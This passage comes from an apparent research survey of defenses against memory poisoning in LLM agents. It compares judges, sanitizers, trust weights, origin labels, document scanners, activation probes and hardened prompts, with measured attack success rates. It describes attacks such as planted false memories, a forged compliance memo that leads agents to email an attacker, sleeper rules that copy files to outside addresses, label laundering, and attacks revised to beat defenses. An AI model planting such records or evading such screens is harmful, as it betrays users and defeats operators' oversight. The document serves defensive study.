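The contrast with *MemPoison* comes mainly from what the records contain. In a typical *MemForm* scenario, the correct policy merges two support tickets only if the account and order numbers match, and the poisoned policy merges them more freely. One of the fabricated experiences describes a merge without a matching account and adds that the customer received the requested information. It contains no command or outside address, and no label shows that the event never happened. A judge has no more reason to reject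 it than to reject the true experience next to it. The poisoned policy is wrong only because the benchmark defines the other as correct, and a help desk could reasonably have adopted either.

Even a judge with access to every fact would have no reason to reject the records used in scope, selection and path poisoning, because they are all true. The harm comes from how the agent generalizes from the records, which ones it keeps and the order in which it reads them. *A-MemGuard*, which compares records with each other, reduced the success of path poisoning from 56.8% to 21.4% but did little against evidence and scope poisoning. Under selection poisoning, the attacker's share rose slightly, from 68.9% to 69.9%.

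In *MemForm*, the judge caused no wrong answers with clean memory on the questions compared, but it hardly ever acted, so it had little opportunity to cause any. The screens that acted more often caused more errors. *A-MemGuard* caused errors on 2.4% of those questions, and Task Shield, a defense that checks whether instructions serve the user's task, on 1.2%. *MemForm* also scores only questions that the agent can answer correctly without memory, so the loss of a useful memory would go unnoticed in many cases.

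These results do not estimate how often such attacks would succeed outside the laboratory. *MemForm* assumes that the attacker can already influence things such as which experiences an agent keeps, and its content class assumes that the attacker can write to the memory. This section uses the benchmark to separate failures of judgment from cases in which there was no poisoned record to find.

### A judge too small for the memo

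Leong's experiment isolates the effect of judge size better than the others because it keeps the attack the same. The forged memo cites a real securities rule and reads like an ordinary compliance notice. Judges with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters did not flag it, but three frontier-model judges did. Leong concludes that the retrieval screens failed because the detectors were too weak, not because of where they were placed.

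Leong's comparison is useful evidence that the poor scores of small judges don't reflect a limit on all judges. PromptArmor's model, Qwen3-8B and both of Leong's small judges are far behind the strongest current models, and only Leong compared small judges with anything better on the same text. But the frontier judges classified documents in a separate test, not inside the running agent. An operator would also need them to let through genuine forwarding rules from a compliance department, which some firms have. The attack runs could show little about false alarms because the agent's collection held only three documents, two of them malicious.

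When the judge fails to reply properly, the system treats the document as "not malicious" and lets it through. Small models are more likely to give malformed answers, so this happens more often with them. Blocking the document instead would stop the agent's document search whenever the judge was down. Neither choice is obviously right, but an operator should count these failures separately from real misjudgments.

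None of the judges or filters that Leong ran inside the agent meaningfully reduced the attack. Removing the tool the agent uses to read its saved facts was the only defense that worked, stopping the attack on eight of nine open models, but it also prevents the agent from using its legitimate saved facts. Some models got around the removal by finding the forged memo again in the document collection, which no screen had cleaned.

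Leong's title refers to the gap between saving a malicious rule and acting on it, which affects how to score a judge. When the user asked only for a draft, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent the email to the attacker in 40 runs each. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, they sent it to the attacker in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. A benchmark that counts only harmful actions can therefore make a malicious record that the judge missed look harmless because the test task didn't trigger it. *MemPoison* avoids part of this problem by logging separately whether the poisoned record entered memory, whether the agent retrieved it and whether it changed the answer.

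### Rejecting compared with rewriting

*MemPoison* and *MemForm* both include a screen that rejects records and one that rewrites them. Neither paper shows that rewriting has its expected advantage of saving the legitimate part of a mixed record.

Erase-and-check, the rewriter in the table, looks for passages that contain suspicious destinations, unauthorized preferences or hidden instructions. It deletes or neutralizes them and checks the result. It rejects the record if the remaining text is still unsafe or no longer useful, and otherwise stores the cleaned version. Gao and colleagues also tested a sanitizer modeled on the design of Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues. This sanitizer strips instruction-like patterns from a record and estimates the remaining risk, including the risk that the record overwrites existing memories. A limit on how much it may remove protects legitimate content.

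Against direct attacks, rewriting and rejecting did about equally well. The attacker succeeded in 12.1% of answers with the judge, 10.8% with erase-and-check and 8.4% with the sanitizer. When Gao and colleagues weighted each family of similar cases equally, the order changed and all three rates were between 9% and 11%. Against split attacks, the judge did seven to eight percentage points better than the rewriters. The gap was largest for dormant attacks, where the attacker succeeded in 19.2% of answers with the judge and about 36% to 37% with either rewriter.

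One explanation is that a rewriter has to find the harmful words, while a judge can reject a record on general suspicion, and a little suspicion is enough when the risk threshold is 0.20. For example, a judge may distrust a stored rule to use a particular supplier for urgent orders because the rule came from a tool and changes how the agent spends money. A rewriter can't cut any part of that rule without removing all of it, so it may leave the record unchanged. In a direct attack that involves a false address, the rewriter has something obvious to delete.

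The judge may also have simply rejected more records of every kind. The three screens differed in their prompts and thresholds as well as in what they did with a suspicious record, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewriting. Their accuracy without an attack was nearly the same, at 93.8% for the judge, 93.1% for erase-and-check and 93.0% for the sanitizer. That test contains no records that mix honest and planted content, which are the ones a rewriter is supposed to salvage. Pulipaka and colleagues' scanner, which cuts planted text out of otherwise legitimate documents, had to handle such mixtures.

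*MemForm*'s sanitizer can keep, reject or rewrite a record. It had no effect on four of the five attack classes and prevented at most three harmful answers under path poisoning. The judge prevented a few in every class. Both screens had so little effect that their ranking is weak evidence about rewriting. A keyword filter in the same test had no effect, and the sanitizer's results are nearly identical to it, which suggests that the sanitizer kept almost every record unchanged. That would be reasonable, since the records contain nothing suspicious to remove.

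The sanitizers in *MemPoison* and *MemForm* both follow the work of Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues. The *MemPoison* version reduced the attacker's overall share of answers from 62.6% to 27.3%, while the *MemForm* version reduced the average over the five classes only from 58.8% to 58.5%. The original sanitizer failed in opposite ways with two models. All three versions share a name and a general plan but use different prompts, thresholds and models. The most important difference is whether the poisoned text they were tested on contains anything a reader could object to.

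## False facts that carry no instruction

A poisoned record can be a single false statement with no command or suspicious address. *MemForm*'s fabricated experiences were close to this, and its judge passed nearly all of them. In *Utility Under Attack*, published in August 2026, Karunanidhi tested plain false statements on Aegis Memory, an open-source memory store for agents. Karunanidhi develops Aegis Memory, so the bad results are easier to believe than the good ones.

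### What 360 plain statements did

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is somewhere in about fifty old chat sessions. Aegis Memory stored each exchange between user and assistant as one record, roughly 250 per question, and returned 15 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 answered from those 15 records, with an accuracy of 0.850 on a sample of 120 questions.

Karunanidhi then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, each question and its true answer. For each question, Haiku generated a plausible false answer and three short exchanges that presented it as true and reused the question's key words. This produced 360 poisoned records, or 1.2% of the store. Haiku wrote them in one pass, and nobody tuned them against the retriever or the screen.

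Accuracy fell to 0.300, from 102 correct answers to 36. Planted records made up 20% of what retrieval returned, so all three planted for a question were typically among the 15 results, and one of them ranked first for every question. The product's four-stage write-time screen refused none of the 360 planted records.

Karunanidhi calls this the least sophisticated attack in its class. The wording is simple, but Haiku was given the exact question the user would later ask. A real attacker would have to guess the question, and if the guess were poor, the poison would not rank at the top. The fall in accuracy may also overstate how often Sonnet gave the false answer. Sonnet was instructed to abstain when the records did not contain the answer, so some of the 66 lost answers may have been abstentions.

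### The same screen against injected instructions

To rule out the simplest explanation for the zero, a weak screen, Karunanidhi compared ten systems on attacks that do carry instructions. The Aegis pipeline first checks a text's length and format, then searches for secrets such as passwords and card numbers, looks for fixed patterns typical of injected commands, and finally asks a language model to classify the text. It flags the text if any stage does.

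The attacks were 263 direct injections, which openly address the model, and 250 indirect injections, which are hidden in tool results. The harmless texts were 339 sentences full of words that trigger injection detectors, 750 ordinary instructions and 750 generated memory entries.

| System | Direct attacks caught | Indirect attacks caught | Trigger-word sentences flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged | Memory entries flagged |
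|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple pattern matching | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 classifier | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM Guard classifier | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Language-model judge, Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
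| Aegis, first three stages | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis, all four stages, GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis, all four stages, Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

The full four-stage pipeline detects injected instructions fairly well, mostly because of its language model, Haiku. The first three stages caught 155 of the 250 indirect attacks, all through the search for secrets, because those attacks contained strings that looked like credentials. The patterns written to detect injection caught none. Haiku alone did better on both kinds of attack than the full pipeline.

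The four-stage pipeline caught 83.2% of indirect attacks in a configuration that flagged 3.5% of the trigger-word sentences. Another configuration flagged 1.5% of those sentences but caught only 62.0% of the attacks. The paper's abstract reports the 83.2% and 1.5% figures together, as if one configuration had achieved both.

### Whether a language model read the 360 records

Karunanidhi says the model stage runs only under certain conditions, one of which is that the content comes from an untrusted channel. The poisoned records were labeled as coming from one. The paper also treats the pipeline that refused none of these records as the same one that caught 83.2%, which includes Haiku.

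Two details suggest that the model stage may have been off. According to the Aegis Memory product page, the setting that enables it is "false" by default. The page describes version 2.4.0, which came out on May 17 according to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, so the default may have changed before Karunanidhi ran the test. The paper's list of models includes GPT-4o-mini and Haiku as classifiers for the ten-system comparison, but no classifier for the memory test.

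If the language-model stage was off, the 360 records went through only format checks, a search for secrets and a list of command patterns. We wouldn't expect those checks to stop a false remark about a user's holiday, so the zero result would not be evidence about language-model judges.

Even if the stage did run, the detection rates in the table count flagged records, while the 0 of 360 counts rejected ones. The model stage rejects a record when its confidence reaches 0.8. At lower confidence, it can flag the record and store it anyway. A model that flagged many records but never reached 0.8 confidence would therefore still have scored zero.

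The two standalone judges were run only on the five test sets in the table, not on the 360 records. Running both on those records would have taken 720 short model calls, plus a set of true statements in the same style to measure false alarms. The judges would probably have caught few of the records, because a prompt for detecting injected instructions gives no grounds for flagging a plain statement. Dash and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter judge that missed more than half of their weak-signal attacks.

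### The argument from missing evidence

Karunanidhi concludes that telling a false assertion from a true one generally requires evidence beyond the text. Suppose a user's sister is getting married on June 14, and an attacker plants a record that gives the date as June 21. The same record could be true for another user. A screen given only the record's text can't distinguish the two cases, however good the model is.

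The argument can be made exact. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that a screen blocks text *x*, let *P* be the distribution of poisoned texts and *Q* the distribution of legitimate ones. The detection rate is then Σ *f*(*x*)*P*(*x*), the false positive rate is Σ *f*(*x*)*Q*(*x*), and

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

The right-hand side, the total variation distance, is zero when attackers and honest users write the same sentences equally often. Any such screen then catches poisoned records at no higher a rate than it discards good ones. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proves a similar bound for a program that must decide from text alone whether a record gives an agent permission to act.

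So the argument doesn't imply a detection rate of zero. A screen that rejected half of all records at random would have stopped about 180 of the 360, along with half of the honest ones. The zero shows only that nothing in these sentences resembled what Aegis screens for.

The distance is also rarely zero in practice. Haiku wrote all the poison in one style, always in groups of three and with the question's wording, and a trained classifier could probably learn that. This gain might disappear when somebody else writes the poison, as might the gain that Dash and colleagues got by retraining a small classifier.

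A language model can also reject some false claims, such as "aspirin is an antibiotic", without looking anything up, because its training supplies the outside evidence. That training is little help with LongMemEval, whose questions mostly concern details of one user's past conversations, or with a hospital's patient numbers. The argument is therefore strongest for the private facts that people want an agent to remember.

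### Judges that had more than the text

In Karunanidhi's test, the store that held the false records also held evidence against them. In a later variant with the same poison, the genuine exchange containing the answer still reached the model for about 119 of the 120 questions. A judge reading all 15 retrieved records together could have noticed that they disagreed. Deciding which answer was true would have been harder, because three records supported the false answer and often only one supported the true one.

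Aegis Memory includes a tool that scans the memory store for incompatible claims, links them with a confidence score and a reason, and leaves an operator to resolve the conflict. Karunanidhi does not report running it on the poisoned store.

Other experiments did give a model more to work with than the record.

| Experiment | What the model could consult | What the bad records were |
|---|---|---|
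| *Memory Is a Derivation* | The conversation from which the memory came | Memories that the conversation did not support, with no attacker |
| *FACTWASH* | The source text of the memory | Misleading rewrites, some with adversarial phrasing |
| *A-MemGuard* | The user's question and the other retrieved records | Planted solutions and redirections |
| Gao and colleagues | The record's source and a summary of the store | Harmful records, including false addresses |
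| *When Agents Remember Too Much* | The user's question, the source and trusted information | False facts and polite requests |

None of them let a language model query a database or a register. The clinical sanitizer of Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used a program, not a language model, to compare answers with the correct ones.

In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a verifier with access to the conversation still admitted most of the memories that the conversation didn't support. The verifier ran on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and checked 391 memories against the chats behind them. Of these, 313 were supported and 78 were bad, meaning unsupported or contradicted. It admitted 84.6% of the bad memories when it saw only the passages each memory cited, 80.8% when it saw a longer stretch of the conversation, and 76.9% when it also used a more detailed checking procedure. The drop from 84.6%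 to 76.9% could easily be chance. The verifier rejected about 10% of the good memories in all three settings, so at best it caught 18 of the 78 bad memories and lost about 30 good ones.

The judge in *FACTWASH* (2026) received each stored memory next to its source and had to decide whether the memory would mislead a later reader. On real output from a memory system, it missed 14 of the 20 memories that a human labeler had flagged. According to its explanations, it saw that the main claim had survived the rewriting but overlooked that a rumor had become a fact. On adversarial phrasing, the judge caught nearly twice as many cases as the paper's own automatic check, so neither method did better on every test. The comparison covers two models and one prompt.

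Both experiments also test an easier task than detecting a lie. An unsupported memory conflicts with its source, and a judge that reads the source carefully can find the mismatch. Haiku's false exchanges were themselves the source, so a judge shown the "original conversation" would have found the user and assistant stating the same false answer.

A different check tests whether a claim is consistent. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) applies one at write time to keep a model's own invented facts out of memory. The check reduced such contamination by 20% to 62% across four models, but rejected 42% of correct facts on one benchmark of real conversations. The paper describes consistency as a proxy for correctness and no substitute for fact-checking. An attacker who plants three statements that agree with each other would presumably pass the check.

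The attacks in *When Agents Remember Too Much* are the most similar to Karunanidhi's, and the extra information seems to have helped there. But the retrieval judge's rule against unverifiable claims from untrusted sources depends on where a claim comes from, so it discards a true statement from a stranger's email as readily as a false one.

### Trust weights at retrieval

Aegis Memory has an origin rule as well, in a softer form. Each record has a trust level that depends on the channel through which it arrived, and retrieval ranks records by a weighted sum whose two main terms are

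score = *w*ₛ · similarity + *w*ₜ · trust.

Trust is 0 for an untrusted record and 0.7 for an ordinary internal one. An untrusted record outranks an internal one when its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7 · *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ. With the released product's weights (*w*ₜ = 0.15 for trust, *w*ₛ = 0.60 for similarity), this threshold is 0.175. The poison was worded like the questions and scored 0.32 higher on similarity, so the trust weighting had no measurable effect.

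Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, so an untrusted record needed a similarity advantage of 0.544 to outrank a trusted one, all else equal. Accuracy recovered to 0.475. To test how these weights affect legitimate records from untrusted sources, Karunanidhi labeled the records that contained the true answers as untrusted and planted no poison. Accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.042, and no answer record reached the model. The untrusted label lowered a record's score by 0.245 points, and there were always enough internal records on the same topic to fill the 15 places.

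The stricter weights reduced retrieval of the poisoned records less than retrieval of benign untrusted records. Poisoned records still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text in the original poisoned store, or more than one record per question, presumably because they copied the question's wording. Karunanidhi proposes replacing the penalty with a fixed cap on the share of untrusted records in each retrieval, but has not built one.

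### Louck's theorem

The weighting assumes that a record keeps its correct trust label. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, examines what happens when an attacker can get rid of the label, which Louck calls laundering. There are three ways to do it:

- The agent reads an untrusted page and saves a note in its own words, so the note looks like the agent's own.
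- A trusted tool returns content that the attacker controls.
- The attacker plants several records that appear to confirm each other.

Louck ranks authority in three levels, from untrusted to agent to trusted. A defense assigns one of these levels to each record, and it is malleable if some laundering step can raise a record's level. The first theorem states that any defense that decides from a record's content, or from a derivation history that laundering can alter, is malleable and lets an untrusted record cause a consequential action such as a payment. The second states that a system is unsafe without origin labels that are fixed when a record is written. The third states that such labels are sufficient for safety if everything derived from the record inherits them, and if an untrusted value can trigger an action only after two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves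 that specific action.

The proofs come from a model checker, a program that goes through every reachable state of a small model. They depend on several assumptions:

- A monitor outside the language model gives every record its true origin, judged by the channel and never by the text.
- The attacker cannot forge that label, break the cryptography or control the channel through which the user approves actions.
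- The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. Louck extends the third theorem toward any size partly by a hand argument.
- The guarantee covers actions. False answers are outside it.

Read literally, the first theorem is too strong. A defense that refuses every action is trivially a function of content, and no laundering can raise the authority it assigns, so the theorem must be limited to defenses that allow actions based on benign-looking content. It also does not give a failure rate, since one unsafe sequence of steps is enough to make a defense unsound. The theorem does not cover a judge that consults a register as well as the record.

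Louck measured how much a content judge can help, though it can't guarantee protection. A language model scored each record from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and the agent ignored records that scored above a threshold. The test used 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions on three models.

| Blocking threshold | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 81 | 0 of 27 |
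| 5 | 3 of 81 | 9 of 27 |
| 20 | 15 of 81 | 23 of 27 |
| 50 | 18 of 81 | 24 of 27 |
| 75 | 21 of 81 | 27 of 27 |
| 100 | 45 of 81 | 27 of 27 |

Louck stresses that no threshold stops every attack without blocking any legitimate action. But a threshold of 75 allowed fewer than half as many successful attacks as a threshold of 100 and blocked none of the 27 legitimate actions, so the laundered records evidently still contained something a judge could flag. Louck's 68% success rate for laundering against content-based defenses comes from a different test, in which a fixed rule accepted a value if any supporting record looked benign or two records agreed.

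The judge's performance also varied with the model that ran it. In a test across eight models with undisguised, disguised and defense-aware attacks, the judge reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.2% to 10.6% overall. With Claude Opus 4.1, it stopped every attack without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. With gpt-5-chat, it flagged nothing, even the most blatant attacks, which looks more like a problem with the prompt or with how its replies were read than a failure of judgment.

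Louck's defense, built on the third theorem, let through no attacks in any of these comparisons. However, it also restricts legitimate information from untrusted sources, which the agent may not act on until two trusted sources confirm it or the user approves it with a click. Louck has not measured how often two such sources exist in practice. Laundering through summarization also occurs outside the laboratory. *Ground Truth First* (2026), which describes a memory library with similar origin rules, reports that the library's first production user encountered it on a real mailbox.

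Karunanidhi's 360 records would not defeat Louck's defense, but only because they change answers without triggering any action. An agent with that defense could still repeat the false answer, with a note on where the claim came from. The note may not help much. In the agent settings that Kwon (2026) constructed for *Manufactured Confidence*, agents ignored a passive "unverified" tag and followed whatever was stated flatly in memory, but one redundant source restored correct decisions.

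## Cleaning documents before the agent reads them, and attackers who adapt

Origin labels and trust weights apply to records that already exist, but a defense can also act earlier, on the document that carries the poison. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this in May 2026 against an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. Text planted in a document leads an assistant to save a false memory about its user, and the memory has no effect until a later session brings up its subject. They tried a scanner that removes the planted text, hardened prompts that tell the assistant not to save it, and probes that look for signs of it inside the model. They tested only the hardened prompts against an attack revised to get past the defense.

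### How often the attack works without a defense

The test set has 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents come from 15 sources, including news, court cases, patents, source code and emails. In the behavior subset (500 pairs), the memory would change what the assistant says, for instance by falsely recording that the user has a brand preference, a political opinion or a debt. In the agent-action subset (200 pairs), it would change what an agent does, for instance by adding a standing rule to copy finished files to an outside address. A language model compared each saved memory with the attacker's version, and an attempt counted as a success only if the two meant the same thing.

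Pulipaka and colleagues ran the attack on six models, both in setups where the assistant saves memories with its own tool and in setups where a separate memory manager saves them. The manager received the user's request and the assistant's reply, but not the document.

| Model | Behavior, own tool | Behavior, separate manager | Agent action, own tool | Agent action, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
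| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks best, especially when the memory would change an agent's actions. Using a separate manager lowered every attack success rate, because the manager sees a planted claim only if it appears in the assistant's reply. In a smaller test on the same assistant replies, the attack succeeded in 64% of attempts when the manager was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as in the table, and in 24% when it was Claude Haiku 4.5.

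Once saved, the memories mostly have no effect until a related request arrives. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the whole attack, from document to altered behavior, on five of the models. It succeeded in 41% to 74% of behavior cases and 3% to 66% of agent-action cases when the request was related, and in at most 1% and 5% when it was unrelated.

### The document scanner

The scanner is a language model that reads the document before the assistant does. Its prompt asks it to look for text meant to command an assistant, and to leave ordinary prose, legal text, code and marketing copy alone. If it finds such text, it returns the opening and closing words of the passage so a program can cut the passage out and keep the rest. Removing the passage also helps when a separate manager writes the memories, because the assistant never reads the planted text.

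Pulipaka and colleagues tried five open-weight models as scanners on 900 documents, 200 of them in languages other than English. Each poisoned document contained one passage built from a set of twenty fixed templates, half aimed at memory and half at general prompt injection. In the table, "detected" is the share of poisoned documents that the scanner flagged. "Located" is the share for which the two phrases the scanner returned matched the true beginning and end of the passage with a similarity above 0.5.

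| Scanner | Detected, behavior | Located, behavior | Detected, agent action | Located, agent action | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.9% | 95.5% | 100% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 97.9% | 92.1% | 99.8% | 94.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.8% | 63.8% | 97.0% | 71.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.8% | 47.8% | 88.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.6% | 34.2% | 85.5% | 47.0% | 0% |

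If each scanner read the 900 clean documents once, finding no false positives is still consistent with a true rate of about 0.3%. The clean documents were probably also easy to classify, because patents and court cases hardly ever address an AI assistant, while the instructions in a code repository sometimes legitimately do.

A model that ignores planted instructions may still be poor at locating them. GPT-OSS-20B flagged 94% of the poisoned behavior documents but located the planted passage in only 64%. In a separate experiment, when it served as the assistant, it did not save the false memory in any of 250 attempts.

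Pulipaka and colleagues do not report how often the attack still worked after scanning, but their table allows a rough estimate. Without a defense, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false behavior memories. If the scanner removed every passage it located, about 4.5% of attacks would succeed with Gemma-4-26B as the scanner and about 66% with Gemma-4-E2B. Discarding every flagged document would reduce these figures to about 0.1% and 29%, but would also discard legitimate content. The estimate assumes that the scanner removes the whole of each passage it locates, which a similarity of 0.5 doesn't guarantee. It also assumes that the twenty templates work as well as the optimized attack used for the table of injection rates, which probably overstates the danger.

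The scanner did not face an adaptive attack. Pulipaka and colleagues report its results only for the twenty templates, and nobody revised the templates after seeing what the scanner caught.

Another of their experiments suggests that attackers who evade the scanner would succeed less often. They compared twenty wordings of the attack with no defense in place. On Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4, direct requests to save a fact succeeded more than 90% of the time, and passing mentions of it succeeded less than 9% of the time. So on these assistants the attack depends on the kind of request that the scanner looks for. But other agents, such as HERMES in the tests of Dash and colleagues, often save plain false statements too, and the scanner is instructed to pass such statements as ordinary prose.

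### Probes inside the model

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's internal activations (its hidden states) instead of the text, as in Liu and colleagues' MIND detector. Pulipaka and colleagues made clean and poisoned versions of 125 documents and trained probes on activations from different layers to distinguish the clean versions from the poisoned ones.

They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows the detection rate at every possible false positive rate. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

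AUROC = *P*(a random poisoned document scores higher than a random clean one),

with ties counted as half. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Pulipaka and colleagues summarize their result as an AUROC above 0.95 from as few as 125 training documents. The best probe exceeded 0.95 on five of the six open-weight models and reached 0.947 on the smallest, Gemma-4-E2B. These scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best of ten probe designs tried on that model. Results were almost the same whether the planted text was at the end of the document or somewhere inside it.

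The probe's AUROC of 0.95 isn't comparable to the scanner's detection rate, though the two numbers look similar. An operator has to choose one threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them, including many that nobody would use. If the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow normal curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of poisoned documents at a false positive rate of 1%, and 22% at a rate of 0.1%. With an AUROC of 0.99, it catches 83% at a rate of 1%. The real scores may be distributed differently, but the example shows why the scanner's figures are more useful to an operator.

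Probes also need access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to outside developers. A probe trained on one open model can work on another if the two models' activations are first aligned mathematically. When this was tested, the transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for similar probes trained on the target model. Without a suitable alignment, it performed close to chance. A probe gives only a score for the whole document, so the operator has to discard the document or pass it to something that can find the planted text.

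Pulipaka and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the probes, but there is reason to expect one to work. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers added optimized text that evaded detectors of "task drift". Like the probes, those detectors read activations to tell whether a document has pulled the model away from the user's task.

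### Hardened prompts and the revised attack

A hardened prompt leaves the document intact and changes the instructions around it. Strictly speaking, it doesn't sanitize anything, because the planted text still reaches the assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions on assistants that save memories through their own tool:

- short rules in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, against saving memories from documents unless the user confirms them;
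- longer rules that an automatic search called GEPA improved by having a language model study the failures;
- markers that label the document as untrusted, followed by a reminder;
- the short rules together with the markers.

They then revised the attack text against the defended set-up and measured again. The table gives injection rates for the behavior subset under the two strongest defenses.

| Model | No defense | Optimized rules, original attack | Optimized rules, revised attack | Rules and markers, original attack | Rules and markers, revised attack |
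|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |
| Average | 90.5% | 1.3% | 17.9% | 14.9% | 14.8% |

The paper's text gives 21.8% for DeepSeek-v4 under the optimized rules and the revised attack, but both of its tables give 25.2%.

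Against the original attack, the optimized rules let through a tenth as many false memories as the rules and markers, so a developer who had seen only that attack would have chosen them. That advantage disappeared under the revised attack. The optimized rules probably did so well at first because the search that produced them was run against the original attack, though on other documents. SENTINEL's 0% on the clinical agent had a similar cause.

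Under the optimized rules, the revised attack raised the rate on the agent-action subset from 2.5% to 37.5% for Kimi-K2.6 and from 2% to 7% for GPT-5.5. The short rules alone were weak even against the original attack, leaving rates of 87% to 97% on the behavior subset for four of the six models.

The revised attack was not always stronger than the original, and it succeeded less often against DeepSeek-v4 with rules and markers. A real attacker could try both and keep the better one, so the higher figure in each pair is more realistic, though even that may be too low. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a single revised text, prepared with the markers in place, so it probably wasn't fitted specifically to the optimized rules. They also developed it on GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model that stood in for the six targets. The zeros for Claude and Gemini therefore show that an attack prepared on another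 model did not carry over to them.

A smaller test supports the same conclusion. When the markers were the only defense, a simple variation of the revised attack raised the rate on behavior memories from 3% to 61% for Kimi-K2.6, but only from 4% to 8% for GPT-5.5.

### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

Let *s*(*a*) be the success rate of attack *a* against a given defense, and let *A* be the set of attacks an attacker could try. An attacker who can test variants will look for the best one, so the protection that the defense really gives is

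1 − max *s*(*a*) over all *a* in *A*.

A test with one fixed attack *a*₀ measures 1 − *s*(*a*₀), which is an upper bound on the protection against an attacker who adapts. Testing a revised attack tightens the bound, but the actual protection may still be lower because a better revision may exist. The bound does not apply to careless attackers, who may succeed less often than the tested attack.

The gap can be large even without a defense. Pulipaka and colleagues also ran an older attack, which planted the false memory in a fake user review. GPT-5.4 saved 3% of the false behavior memories from that attack and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved none, compared with 99.4% and 64.2% under the optimized attack. A developer who tested only the older attack could have concluded that neither model needed protection.

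Research on prompt injection without memory has found the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two prompt defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that read untrusted tool results. One defense marked text to separate trusted from untrusted content, similar to the markers above, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automatic search for better attacks raised the rate above 95% for both defenses, and human testers found 265 successful attacks against the first and 178 against the second. On several models, attacks succeeded far less often against the markers in the memory experiment, but the search there was probably weaker. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* reports that another group bypassed all eight defenses against indirect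 injection that it evaluated.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to get a model to reveal secrets, revising them over hundreds of rounds. It tested nine defense configurations, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result doesn't transfer directly to memory, because a program can search a response for a known secret, but there is no list of the false things an attacker might want remembered. The nearest equivalent is a rule in code about who may cause a write or an action, such as Louck's requirement of independent trusted sources or the user's approval.

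### Which memory defenses faced such attacks

Few studies of memory defenses have used attacks built or revised to beat the defense being tested. Chen and colleagues used such attacks against a perplexity filter, Deshmukh and colleagues against their own metadata check, and Pulipaka and colleagues against hardened prompts. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* used them against SENTINEL's rules and A-MemGuard's comparison of records. Louck's tests of a language-model judge included some defense-aware attacks.

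Only the A-MemGuard and Louck tests use a language model to judge stored records. A-MemGuard did not protect the clinical agent. Louck's judge did better, but its average result covers both defense-aware attacks and cruder ones.

The other judge results, including those of Dong and colleagues and *When Agents Remember Too Much*, mostly come from attacks that nobody revised to get past the judge. An attacker who adapts would only lower the detection rates, so the high rates are upper bounds, and the low rates still show that the judges miss many attacks.

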